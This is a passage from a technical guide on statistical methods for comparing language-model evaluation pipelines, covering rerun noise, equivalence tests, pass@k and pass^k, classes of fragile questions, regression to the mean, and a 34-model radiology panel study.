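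Averaged over all questions, the excess disagreement between pipelines is the mean squared change in success probability, not the share of questions that changed. If 21% of results differ between pipelines and 15% differ between reruns, the excess is 6 points. That excess could mean that 12 of the 200 questions went from always right to always wrong, or that every question's success probability changed by about 0.24.

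One run per pipeline can't give this estimate. Suppose that both pipelines always get 95 of the 200 questions right and have a 72% chance of getting each of the other 105 right, so retrieval has no effect on any question. With one run of each pipeline, on average about 150 questions would be right in both, 21 would flip in each direction, and 8 would be wrong in both, which is almost exactly the example table. If every answer were perfectly repeatable, the same table would mean that retrieval had changed 42 results. The average of (p − q)² is 0 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

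The missing information is p² and q². A single zero-shot result, recorded as 1 or 0, averages p, and so does its square, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0. The product of two independent zero-shot results averages p², and the product of two independent retrieval results averages q². Two runs of each pipeline are therefore enough. If the zero-shot results are x₁ and x₂ and the retrieval results are y₁ and y₂, then (y₁ − x₁)(y₂ − x₂) averages (q − p)² over repeated experiments. This product can be −1 for a single question, and dropping the negative values would make the overall average too high.

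Estimating the two success probabilities, p and q, from more runs and squaring their difference also gives too high a result, because chance differences between the estimates add to the square. With T runs per pipeline, the average excess is [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/T, and adding questions doesn't remove it. Wang tested a closely related estimate with five runs per question on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Without a correction for the small number of runs, the typical error was about 70% of the true value, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

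Ning applied the subtraction to a retrieval pipeline whose document collection grew from one part of a web archive to seven. The model, prompt and number of retrieved documents stayed the same, and the model answered each of 400 questions twice with each collection. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Answers from different collections differed in meaning 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for repeated answers from the same collection, an excess of about 10.3 points. Ning compared the answers themselves, so a switch from one wrong answer to another also counts. If answers are marked only as right or wrong, Ning's formula reduces to (p − q)².

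The raw figures depended heavily on what counted as a change. When Ning compared the exact wording of answers after minor clean-up, 81.2% differed between collections, but 74.8% also differed between repeats. Without the repeats, nearly all of that variation would have looked like an effect of the larger collection.

On 40 of the 400 questions, each pipeline gave the same answer twice, but the two pipelines' answers differed. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since a question with two equally likely answers in both pipelines produces this pattern one time in eight. More runs of these questions would help show which differences are real, as Jarmak's experience with a coding evaluation suggests. One configuration seemed to raise a task's score by 0.300, but both configurations scored 0.800 in all three further runs.

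### Irrelevant text and reversed problems

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) measured how individual answers change when irrelevant text comes before the question. The study used ten texts of 10,000 tokens each, made of random strings of three to eight letters. Eight models answered up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. The models ran without written reasoning or at their lowest reasoning setting.

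For each question, Zhang and colleagues calculated the change in success rate when text was added. *Instability* is the average size of this change, ignoring its direction. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop among the 10% of questions that got worse the most. Both measures are above zero even if the text has no effect, because estimated success rates vary by chance. To estimate this noise, they simulated comparisons with both sides drawn from the answers without added text, then subtracted the average result from the observed figures.

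The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy without added text (%) | Net change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
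| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy didn't change, but its success rate on individual questions moved by an average of 4.3 points and fell by 19.7 points in the worst tenth of questions. Across all four benchmarks, accuracy moved by no more than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. Larger changes included an 8.5-point gain for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

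Noise sometimes accounts for most of the observed instability. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, the observed instability was 6.6 points, of which 5.3 were noise. Using the same runs to choose the worst questions and measure their decline also exaggerates the decline, because some questions are chosen for drops that were due to chance. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the uncorrected worst-tail degradation was 36.8 points, but it was 29.0 when Zhang and colleagues used half the runs to choose the questions and the other half to measure them. Anyone listing the questions a new pipeline has broken faces the same problem and can split the runs in the same way.

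The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Changes measured in two halves of one model's runs had an average correlation of 0.73, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference between models. Questions on which a model was already uncertain tended to change more, but uncertainty didn't predict whether the model would do better or worse on them. A list of one model's fragile questions may therefore be of little use for another model.

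Random letters are an artificial test, but random web pages and earlier questions and answers also caused instability. Retrieval adds text as well as evidence, so some of the flips between zero-shot and retrieval pipelines may come from the extra text alone. A run with irrelevant passages of the same length would help to measure how many. Written reasoning reduced the effect without removing it. GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points when it reasoned step by step.

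A similar table of flips can show how a model responds to a changed problem. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*REVERSEMATH*, 2026) hid one number in a mathematics problem, supplied the original answer, and asked for the hidden number. They tested 20 models on six benchmarks, with ten responses per problem, and used the majority result to sort each pair of original and reversed problems into right–right, right–wrong, wrong–right or wrong–wrong. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.0% on both versions of MATH-500. Several models had many flips in both directions, notably those in the Qwen families.

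Models from the same family tended to fail on the same reversed problems. These flips come from changing the problem rather than the pipeline, and a reversed problem can be harder than the original. Sorting by majority also means that a small drop, from six correct responses in ten to four, counts as a full flip.

### Showing that two pipelines are about equally accurate

Retrieval could still be clearly harmful or clearly useful in the worked example, so the p-value of 0.88 isn't evidence that it leaves accuracy unchanged. With b + c flips among n questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(b + c)/n, or √42/200 = 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −5 to +7 points.

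An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference the evaluator would accept as unimportant. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out a gain that large. If both succeed at the 5% level, the pipelines are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin. A non-inferiority test needs only the test for a loss, and is the better choice when a gain would be welcome.

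In the example, the 90% interval runs from −4.3 to +6.3 points. With a margin of 5 points, retrieval passes the non-inferiority test but not the equivalence test, because a gain of more than 5 points is still possible. With a margin of 2 points, it fails both tests.

A difference between two pipelines can also be statistically significant and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) reports such a result for language models solving puzzles in English and Korean. With 900 pairs of puzzles per model, McNemar's test found a significant difference between the languages for four of 12 models. Those four differences were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The right margin depends on how the models will be used, and with a margin of 3 points, not all 12 would have passed.

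The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, or they can choose one that the data satisfy. In the worked example, any margin above 6.3 points would pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated after the results, but it treats them only as bounds on how large an effect could be and does not declare equivalence. This is reasonable for a study that set no margin in advance.

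Showing equivalence often takes more questions than a benchmark has. Let f be the share of flips and m the margin. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires n questions, with

n ≥ (2.93 × √f / m)²

If 21% of results flip between two pipelines, showing that they are equivalent takes about 720 questions for a margin of 5 points and about 4,500 for a margin of 2 points. Any real difference between the pipelines raises these numbers. A non-inferiority test needs only one of the two equivalence tests to succeed, which lowers the factor in the sample-size formula from 2.93 to 2.49. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 questions, with 9.1% of results going from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions, but this uses the factor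 of 2.49, which gives only about a 60% chance that both tests succeed. An 80% chance would take about 3,800 questions. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

Repeating runs can reduce the number of questions needed, by an amount that follows from the (p − q)² result. If 6 of the 21 points of disagreement come from real effects on individual questions and 15 from rerun variation, averaging T runs per pipeline replaces f with 0.06 + 0.15/T. With five runs, f falls to 0.09, and a margin of 2 points requires about 1,930 questions instead of 4,500. However, five runs on 1,930 questions take more model calls than one run on 4,500.

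Two pipelines can have equivalent accuracy however many answers flip, provided that gains and losses nearly cancel. If users or other software rely on particular answers staying the same, the evaluator also needs to set a limit on the average of (p − q)² in advance and check that the upper end of the average's confidence interval is below that limit. Ning calculated that interval by drawing random samples of whole questions, keeping all the answers to each question together so that repeated runs did not count as extra questions.

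## Sorting questions into fragile and consistently correct

The average squared change in success probability measures how much a new pipeline disturbs a model's answers, but it doesn't identify the questions affected. To find them, an evaluator can run each question several times in each pipeline and sort the questions into classes. A question is consistently correct if the model gets it right on every run, consistently wrong if the model never gets it right, and fragile if the results are mixed. (Classes based on how many models in a panel answer correctly are a different measure.)

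In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5.1 four times on their benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. The agent answers by running a simulation program and reading its output. It got 42 questions right every time and 40 wrong every time. The other 118 (59%) were fragile, meaning the agent got them right in some runs and wrong in others.

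Fragile questions can also be much rarer. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, at a low temperature. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

These classes describe the runs so far. More runs can only make the fragile class larger, because a single failure removes a question from the consistently correct class and later successes cannot return it.

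### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for agents that have to succeed every time. For a question with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

The true p is unknown, so evaluators estimate both from n runs with c successes:

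pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. If a model gets a question right on three of four runs, three of the six possible pairs of runs contain two successes and none contains two failures, so pass^2 is 0.5 and pass@2 is 1. The benchmark's figure is the average over its questions.

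Putting the observed rate c/n into the first pair of formulas makes a model seem steadier than it is. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. It also overestimates pass^k. For the chemistry agent, the shortcut gives a pass@4 of 72% and a pass^4 of 28%, while the unbiased estimates are 80% and 21%.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k measures fragility. With k = 2, the gap is 2p(1 − p), the probability that two runs disagree, which is 32% for the chemistry agent. When k equals the number of runs, the estimated gap is the share of fragile questions, which is 80% − 21% = 59% for the same agent. The gap grows with k, so only gaps with the same k are comparable. In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, a gap of 37.4 points. Devstral-2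 with nano-agent had 76.2% and 49.1%, a gap of 27.1 points.

The gap is also small for an agent that fails consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks of one type. Its pass@3 and pass^3 on those tasks were both zero, so there was no gap between them.

Both estimators assume that the runs are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this requires earlier attempts to leave nothing behind that affects later ones. If an agent edits files or a database, the evaluator has to restore them before each run.

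### A transition table for 100 questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions five times each zero-shot, and then five times each in an agentic pipeline. A transition table counts how many questions move from each class to each other class. These results are invented:

| Zero-shot class | Consistently correct with agent | Fragile with agent | Consistently wrong with agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
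| Consistently correct | 41 | 10 | 4 | 55 |
| Fragile | 7 | 13 | 2 | 22 |
| Consistently wrong | 8 | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| Total | 56 | 28 | 16 | 100 |

The number of consistently correct questions barely changes, from 55 to 56, although 14 questions leave that class and 15 enter it.

The top row covers questions that the model always answered correctly alone. With the agent, 41 of them stay consistently correct. Ten become fragile, which means the agent sometimes gets them wrong. The other four are wrong every time, and these are the most important to read closely, since the cause may be something specific, such as a misleading page that every search returns or an answer format that the grader can't read.

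In the middle row, seven fragile questions seem to become reliable and two become consistently wrong. The 13 that stay fragile may still have changed a lot, because a question that drops from four correct runs to one is still fragile.

In the bottom row, eight questions go from always wrong to always right with the agent, as might happen when a search supplies a missing fact. Five more are now answered correctly on some runs, and ten are still always answered wrong.

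### Taking chance for a transition

In all, 36 questions change class, but the pipeline doesn't cause many of these changes. A question with a success probability of 0.8 passes all five runs 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and is then classed as consistently correct. In the next five runs, it fails at least once 67% of the time, even if its success probability stays the same. An evaluator who sees five successes followed by a failure may conclude that the new pipeline caused the failure.

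The invented set contains 30 such questions, each with a success probability of 0.8 in both pipelines. On average, about ten of them pass all five zero-shot runs, and about seven of those ten then fail at least once with the agent. Another seven or so are fragile in the zero-shot runs but consistently correct with the agent.

A control table shows how many moves to expect by chance. The evaluator runs the zero-shot pipeline five more times and compares the two batches. For the invented set, the average result, rounded to whole questions, would be:

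| First zero-shot batch | Consistently correct in second batch | Fragile in second batch | Consistently wrong in second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently correct | 48 | 7 | 0 |
| Fragile | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Consistently wrong | 0 | 0 | 23 |

In the control, fourteen questions change class even though the pipeline stays the same. Chance would therefore produce all seven moves from fragile to consistently correct in the first table, and about seven of the ten moves in the opposite direction. We can't tell from the control which three of those ten are real. The four questions that went from always right to always wrong are much clearer evidence of a real change, since no question does this in the control.

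The agentic pipeline needs its own control because its runs may vary more than zero-shot runs do. Even a small control can reveal unstable answers. In *CrossProjection* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning about buildings, the model Terra answered the same 96 inputs twice and got 46 right each time, but ten answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right.

Without a control for variation between runs, a comparison can overstate how many errors the tools cause. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 answered 78 of 200 four-option questions correctly without tools, but the agent got 32 of those 78 (41%) wrong. They interpret such losses as the agent loop causing errors on questions the model could already answer. However, their counts from four agent runs imply that when one run gets a question right, another gets it wrong 32% of the time. Random guessing would also get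 about 50 of the 200 questions right, so many of the 78 correct answers may have been lucky. Repeating the test without tools would show how many of the 78 questions the model can reliably answer.

### Regression to the mean

The model answers some questions correctly on every run partly by luck, so questions with perfect records score lower as a group in the next batch, an effect called regression to the mean. In the invented set, the 55 consistently correct questions score 100% in the first zero-shot batch by definition, but about 96% in the second batch and 86% with the agent. The agent's real effect on them is therefore a loss of about 10 points, although a simple before-and-after comparison would show 14. Questions that were wrong on every run tend to improve for the same reason.

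*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found a strong pattern of this kind when comparing Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten runs per question. Among the questions analysed, the older model got 454 right on at most two runs, and 163 of these counted as reliably improved and none as worse. It got 187 right on at least eight runs, and 105 of these counted as worse and none as improved. Cacioli attributes the pattern partly to regression to the mean. The analysis also exaggerates the pattern because it excluded extreme questions that did not change, namely those that both versions always got right or always got wrong.

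### More runs, split runs and shrinkage

A perfect record is stronger evidence of consistent correctness when it covers more runs. The last column below gives the lowest success probability p that n correct answers in n runs do not rule out at the 95% level, found by solving pⁿ = 0.05.

| Runs, all correct | Chance of this record if p = 0.8 | Lowest p not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.55 |
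| 10 | 11% | 0.74 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.86 |
| 50 | below 0.01% | 0.94 |

A model that answers a question correctly five times in a row could still fail it almost half the time. Raising the lower confidence limit on its accuracy to 0.95 takes 59 correct runs in a row, which is usually too expensive with agents.

Splitting the runs, as in the experiment with irrelevant text, removes selection bias with less computation. If the first zero-shot batch is used to select the consistently correct questions, their success rate in the second batch (about 96% in the invented set) is the fair baseline for the agent. *LivingArena* (2026), in which language models question one another, uses a similar split to look for weak subjects. Two games identified subjects in which a model had made a mistake, and two later games tested the same subjects with new questions. The model failed 31.4% of those questions,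 compared with 7.1% in control subjects, so the weaknesses were not just bad luck on the first questions.

Shrinkage uses the results on all the questions to correct the estimate for each one. The usual version is a beta-binomial model, which assumes that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. If a and b are well below 1, most questions are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the parameters by finding the values that make the observed success counts most likely. For a question with u successes in m runs, the updated distribution is Beta(a + u, b + m − u), as *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) sets out, and its mean is

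(a + u) / (a + b + m)

The chemistry agent answered 200 questions four times each, and the numbers of questions with zero, one, two, three and four correct runs were 40, 44, 34, 40 and 42. With a = b = 1, which makes every success probability equally likely, the model predicts 40 of each, close to the observed counts. A question with four correct runs out of four then has an estimated success probability of (1 + 4)/(2 + 4), or 0.83, instead of 1. The chance that the agent also answers it correctly in the next four runs is 5/9, so about 19 of the 42 "always right" questions would lose that label in four more runs. Across all three classes, about 35% of the 200 questions would change class even with the same pipeline.

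A question answered correctly on every run so far is more likely to stay correct if the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails most questions in the benchmark. In the programming study by Zhou and colleagues, the median intraclass correlation was 0.74. In a beta-binomial model, this correlation equals 1/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the parameters of the beta distribution. If half of all runs succeed on a benchmark with a correlation of 0.74, a question with five correct runs has about an 88% chance of being answered correctly on all of the next five. With a = b = 1, the chance is only 55%.

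Shrinkage can mislead when a benchmark mixes easy recall with hard calculation, because it pulls the estimates for both kinds of question toward an average that describes neither. If there are enough questions, the evaluator can fit each kind separately. The evaluator should also fit each pipeline separately, because an agent may make results more or less polarised.

### Choosing thresholds

Requiring success on every run becomes stricter as runs are added. If a model has a 0.99 probability of answering a question correctly on each run, it has a 39% chance of failing at least once in 50 runs, yet few users would call that question fragile. With more than about ten runs, it makes more sense to require a minimum share of correct runs.

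A looser threshold keeps more of the reliable questions but also lets in more unreliable ones. If nine correct runs out of ten are enough, a question with a success probability of 0.95 qualifies 91% of the time and one with 0.8 qualifies 38% of the time. If all ten must be correct, these rates fall to 60% and 11%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) describes G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a given share of k runs succeed. It also describes a version that avoids depending on one cutoff by averaging G-Pass@k over shares from one half to one.

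With any threshold, some small changes count as transitions and some large ones do not. If the cutoff is 0.9, a fall in success probability from 0.92 to 0.88 moves a question from consistently correct to fragile, while a fall from 0.85 to 0.15 leaves it fragile. The evaluator should therefore test the change in each question's success probability directly.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, classified 900 questions by how their success rates changed across three successive GPT models, running each question 50 times on each model. A question counted as improved or regressed only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant on a Fisher exact test, which compares two sets of right and wrong counts, after correction for the number of questions. It counted as equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely within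 20 points of zero. All other questions were inconclusive. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 of 100 olympiad mathematics problems improved, 15 regressed, 67 were equivalent and 9 were inconclusive.

Raising the minimum change from 20 to 25 points reduced the number of clear changes from 24 to 18, so a quarter of them had passed the 20-point minimum by less than 5 points. Lowering the minimum to 10 points raised the number to 26. Reporting the counts at several thresholds shows how many changes fall close to the minimum.

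*Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing a regression check before using it on a real release, to find out whether it raises false alarms when nothing has changed and how large a regression it can catch. To check for false alarms, Xu and Wu pooled both models' results on each question, split them at random into two groups of 50 and reran the classification. They did this 1,000 times, and the procedure found no changes in at least 95% of the shuffles. Shuffling can't reveal whether the model service drifted between the two models' test periods, but a second batch from the same model on a different day could.

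They also measured how much a single run would have missed by drawing one run per model at random for each question. Over nine comparisons, these single runs produced 396 flips. Only 207 matched a reliable change in the same direction, and 51 were on questions that the 50 runs had shown to be equivalent. Of the 457 reliable changes, 232 did not appear as flips.

Using the same margin of error for every question can undo much of the benefit of repeated runs. Cacioli calculates one standard error for each pair of models. For the two Llama models, any change of more than 0.167 counts as reliable, which with ten runs means a difference of at least two correct answers. A question that both models have an even chance of answering correctly would show a difference at least that large about half the time. The standard error is an average that includes many questions with no variation, so it is too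 small for the fragile ones.

The class counts are most useful when reported with the changes in accuracy they are based on. A table showing the number of correct runs for each question in both pipelines lets readers apply their own thresholds, and a plot of the changes shows whether accuracy changed a lot on a few questions or slightly on many.

### Consistent answers that are wrong

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, looked for stable but wrong answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received the same table of gene statistics from lung cancer samples, with ten runs per prompt at temperature 0. The table listed how strongly each gene's activity differed between two groups of samples, with an adjusted p-value. Riasat used these values, calculated by the standard statistical program DESeq2, as a fixed reference for the answers.

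In one prompt, Riasat gave the models 127 borderline genes and asked for the 20 most likely to be real findings. Riasat compared lists with the Jaccard index, the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either. Each model's ten lists contained the same genes, for an index of 1.00. Agreement with the reference list was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 (five of the 20 genes matched) and 0.00 for Claude.

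The low score for GPT-5.2 is weak evidence of an error. The prompt required a choice based on both the size of the difference and the p-value, but the reference ranked genes by p-value alone, so a model could follow the instructions and still differ from the reference. Claude's results on two other prompts are clearer evidence of error. On a prompt for a ranked list, it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. On a prompt for all genes below a strict cutoff, the correct answer was an empty list because no genes qualified. GPT-5.2 and Gemini returned one, while Claude's score of 0.00 implies that it named genes.

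The experiment used only one data table, so it shows that perfectly repeatable errors occur, but not how often. Low accuracy and high consistency also occur together on larger benchmarks. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) asked nine open models the same questions with five random seeds at temperature 0.7. Qwen2 7B, the smallest model, had low accuracy but was the most consistent on two of the three benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, two of its answers to the same question agreed 92.5% of the time.

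Recording the model's answer on each run, as well as whether it was right, helps explain why it consistently fails a question. If it gives a different wrong answer each time, it is probably guessing. If it gives the same one every time, it may have a fixed misconception, the pipeline may be supplying bad evidence, or the answer key may be wrong. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a problem to which Qwen3-32B answered 6 on all 20 runs and received no credit, while the smaller Qwen3-8B answered 12 every time and received full credit. The answer key was wrong because software had incorrectly extracted the reference answer from a correct solution.

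## Testing whether a correct answer survives a change of model

To test whether a correct answer would survive a switch to another model, an evaluator can give the question to a fixed panel of different models and count how many get it right. If nearly all of them do, the answer would survive almost any switch, but if only half do, it depends on which model is used. Repeated runs of one model show only how reliably that model answers the question.

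Farajiamiri and colleagues tested whether correct answers survive a change of model in two pipelines, using 34 models and 169 multiple-choice radiology questions that describe the images in words. Each model answered every question once zero-shot and once with a written evidence report, which gave 11,492 answers. Benchmark-RadQA has 104 questions with four options, mostly from published cases. Board-RadQA has 65 questions with five options and follows the German board examination for radiologists. The models range from Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

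### One report for every model

To produce the reports, Mistral Large extracted the clinical keywords from each question. A separate module for each answer option searched Radiopaedia, first by the option's name and then with clinical details added, and GPT-4o-mini wrote up the evidence. GPT-4o-mini saw the keywords and options but not the full question, so any detail Mistral Large left out could be missing from the report. The models being tested did see the full question.

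All 34 models read the same reports, and none of them searched, picked sources or decided when to stop. The experiment therefore measures how different models use identical evidence, not how stable their answers would be if each did its own research. The study's wording changed to reflect this. The March 2026 preprint was titled *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), but the version published in August drops "agentic" from the title and refers to the second pipeline as "shared-evidence". Some results also differ between the two versions. The figures here come from the published one, except for results on single questions, which come from the preprint's supplement.

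### Entropy, majority fraction and panel robustness

Let p(o) be the share of the 34 models that choose option o. The study describes each question with three numbers:

- Answer entropy, H = −Σ p(o) ln p(o), measures how widely the answers are spread. It is 0 if all models choose the same option and 1.39 if they split evenly over four.
- Majority fraction, M, is the largest p(o), the share of models that choose the most popular answer, right or wrong.
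- Panel robustness, R, is the share of models that choose the correct answer.

Questions with R below 0.4 are in the low class, those with R of 0.8 or more are in the high class, and the rest are medium. With 34 models, a question needs 14 correct answers to count as medium and 28 to count as high.

Two questions from Benchmark-RadQA show how these measures can move together or apart.

| | Question 2, zero-shot | Question 2, with report | Question 5, zero-shot | Question 5, with report |
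|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.05 | 0.13 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| M | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Models correct | 20 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| R | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Class | medium | high | medium | low |

On question 2, the zero-shot entropy fits a split of 21, 7, 3 and 3 models over the four options:

H = −(21/34 × ln 21/34 + 7/34 × ln 7/34 + 2 × 3/34 × ln 3/34) = 1.05

With the report, 33 models chose the correct option and one chose another, so H fell to 0.13 while M and R both rose to 0.97.

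On question 5, H also fell and M rose, so the models agreed more by both measures. But the number of models that answered correctly dropped from 15 to 6, and the most common answer changed from the right one to a wrong one. Someone who looked only at agreement between models would have mistaken this for an improvement.

R also gives the chance that a correct answer survives a random switch. If k of the 34 models are right and a user switches from one of them to another model at random, the new model is also right with probability (k − 1)/33. This probability is 58% zero-shot and 97% with the report for question 2, but 42% and 15% for question 5. The preprint lists k for the first ten questions of each dataset. Over those 20 questions, a correct answer would survive a random switch 83% of the time zero-shot and 94% of the time with the reports. Real switches aren't random, since people often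 move to a newer version of the same model.

M and R should be equal whenever the most popular answer is correct, but in the supplement they often aren't. On question 2, the zero-shot M corresponds to 21 models and R to 20. On question 6, with the report, M corresponds to 20 models giving a "correct" majority answer, but R corresponds to only 11 correct models. Farajiamiri and colleagues applied their extraction rule only to responses already judged wrong, so the mismatch may come from responses that were judged wrong but from which the rule extracted the correct option. Small differences between M and R therefore mean little in this study.

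### What the reports changed

| All 169 questions | Zero-shot | With reports |
|---|---|---|
| Median H | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Median M | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Mean R | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Median R | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| High class | 50% | 72% |
| Medium class | 41% | 17% |
| Low class | 9% | 11% |

With the reports, one of the 34 models dissented on the typical question. Entropy fell on 115 questions, rose on 31 and stayed the same on 23. Correct answers rose from 4,269 to 4,664 out of 5,746.

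The choice of model matters most for questions in the medium class, which shrank by more than half. Most of the questions that left it moved up, but the low class also grew slightly. Wrong answers in the low class are harder to fix, because switching models or asking a second one will usually produce another wrong answer.

Farajiamiri and colleagues write that R improved on 45 questions, fell on 12 and stayed unchanged on 112, but these figures count moves between classes, not all changes in R. Benchmark-RadQA 1, for example, went from no correct models to seven and counts as unchanged because it stayed in the low class. A question can also change class because of a single model, from 27 correct to 28. The largest drop in R was 0.74, on a Board-RadQA question that a net 25 fewer models answered correctly. It started in the medium class, which has at most 27 correct models, so at most two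 still answered it correctly after reading the report.

At least 80% of the models agreed on an answer while fewer than 40% were right on one question zero-shot and on three questions with the reports. Question 65 of Benchmark-RadQA is in both groups. It mentions a biopsy that showed cancer in one lesion and then asks about another. Zero-shot, 94% of the models answered that the second lesion was a metastasis, but the answer key lists it as dead fat tissue. With the report, 82% still agreed on the wrong answer, so the report didn't cause this failure.

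In question 60, a patient with bone cancer collapses after surgery and has blockages in the arteries of the lungs. Most models chose a blood clot, the more common cause, but the reference answer is tumour fragments. According to the preprint, nothing in the description distinguishes the two. The reference answer may have been clear from the original images, which the question leaves out. On question 59, no model answered correctly when given the report, and 82% chose the same wrong option.

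Two secondary analyses add little. Longer answers were no more likely to be right. When models had the reports, the median length was 660 tokens for correct answers and 668 for wrong ones. Three radiologists also rated how harmful each of the 572 wrong options in the two datasets would be, but their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). They rated every wrong option regardless of how often models chose it, so the ratings don't describe the errors models made.

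### Fewer correct majorities with higher accuracy

The reports raised average accuracy by 7 points, yet the number of questions with a correct majority answer fell from 153 to 149. Example questions 2 and 5 show how this can happen. On question 2, the report added 13 correct answers, but the most popular answer was already right. On question 5, the report removed nine correct answers and turned a correct majority into a wrong one. Together, the two questions gained four correct answers and lost one correct majority.

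The count is flawed because Farajiamiri and colleagues calculated M from only the first four options to treat both datasets alike, although Board-RadQA has five. The fifth option is the correct answer to three questions, so the majority on those can never count as correct. Board-RadQA 9 appears to be one of them. With the report, 31 of 34 models answered it correctly, but the supplement gives an M of 0.06 and marks the majority as wrong. The question's entropy of 0.35 fits a split of 31, 2 and 1, so H, unlike M, seems to include the fifth option.

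This flaw probably doesn't explain the fall. If most models got all three questions right in both pipelines, the corrected counts are 156 and 152, which still differ by four. The class sizes support this. Board-RadQA had about one question in the low class zero-shot and three with the reports. Adding the three affected questions gives four and six wrong majorities, matching the reported numbers.

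Leaving the fifth option out of M could also hide failures. The question that lost 25 correct answers ended with at least 32 models wrong, but it isn't on the list of high-agreement failures. Either the wrong answers were spread over several options, or many models chose the fifth.

A fall of four questions is weak evidence that the reports made majority voting worse. Even if the reports turned four correct majorities wrong and corrected none, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125. In these data, though, voting gained nothing from the 7-point rise in average accuracy. By the corrected counts, a vote of all 34 models would score about 92% zero-shot and 90% with the reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 91% with the reports, but that figure is biased upward because the model was picked as the best of 34 after the scores were known.

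### Retrieval with and without the written report

The published version adds an experiment that was not in the preprint. It tests 15 of the models in a middle condition, with the top-ranked Radiopaedia passages but no evidence report, and compares the results with those from the zero-shot and evidence-report conditions.

| Median over 169 questions, 15 models | Zero-shot | Retrieved passages | Evidence report |
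|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| M | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The median number of correct models rose from 12 to 13 with the passages and to 14 with the reports. On average, the passages raised R by 0.02 (p = 0.092), and the reports raised it by another 0.03 (p = 0.003). Farajiamiri and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone makes models agree more and that the written synthesis is what makes their correct answers more reproducible.

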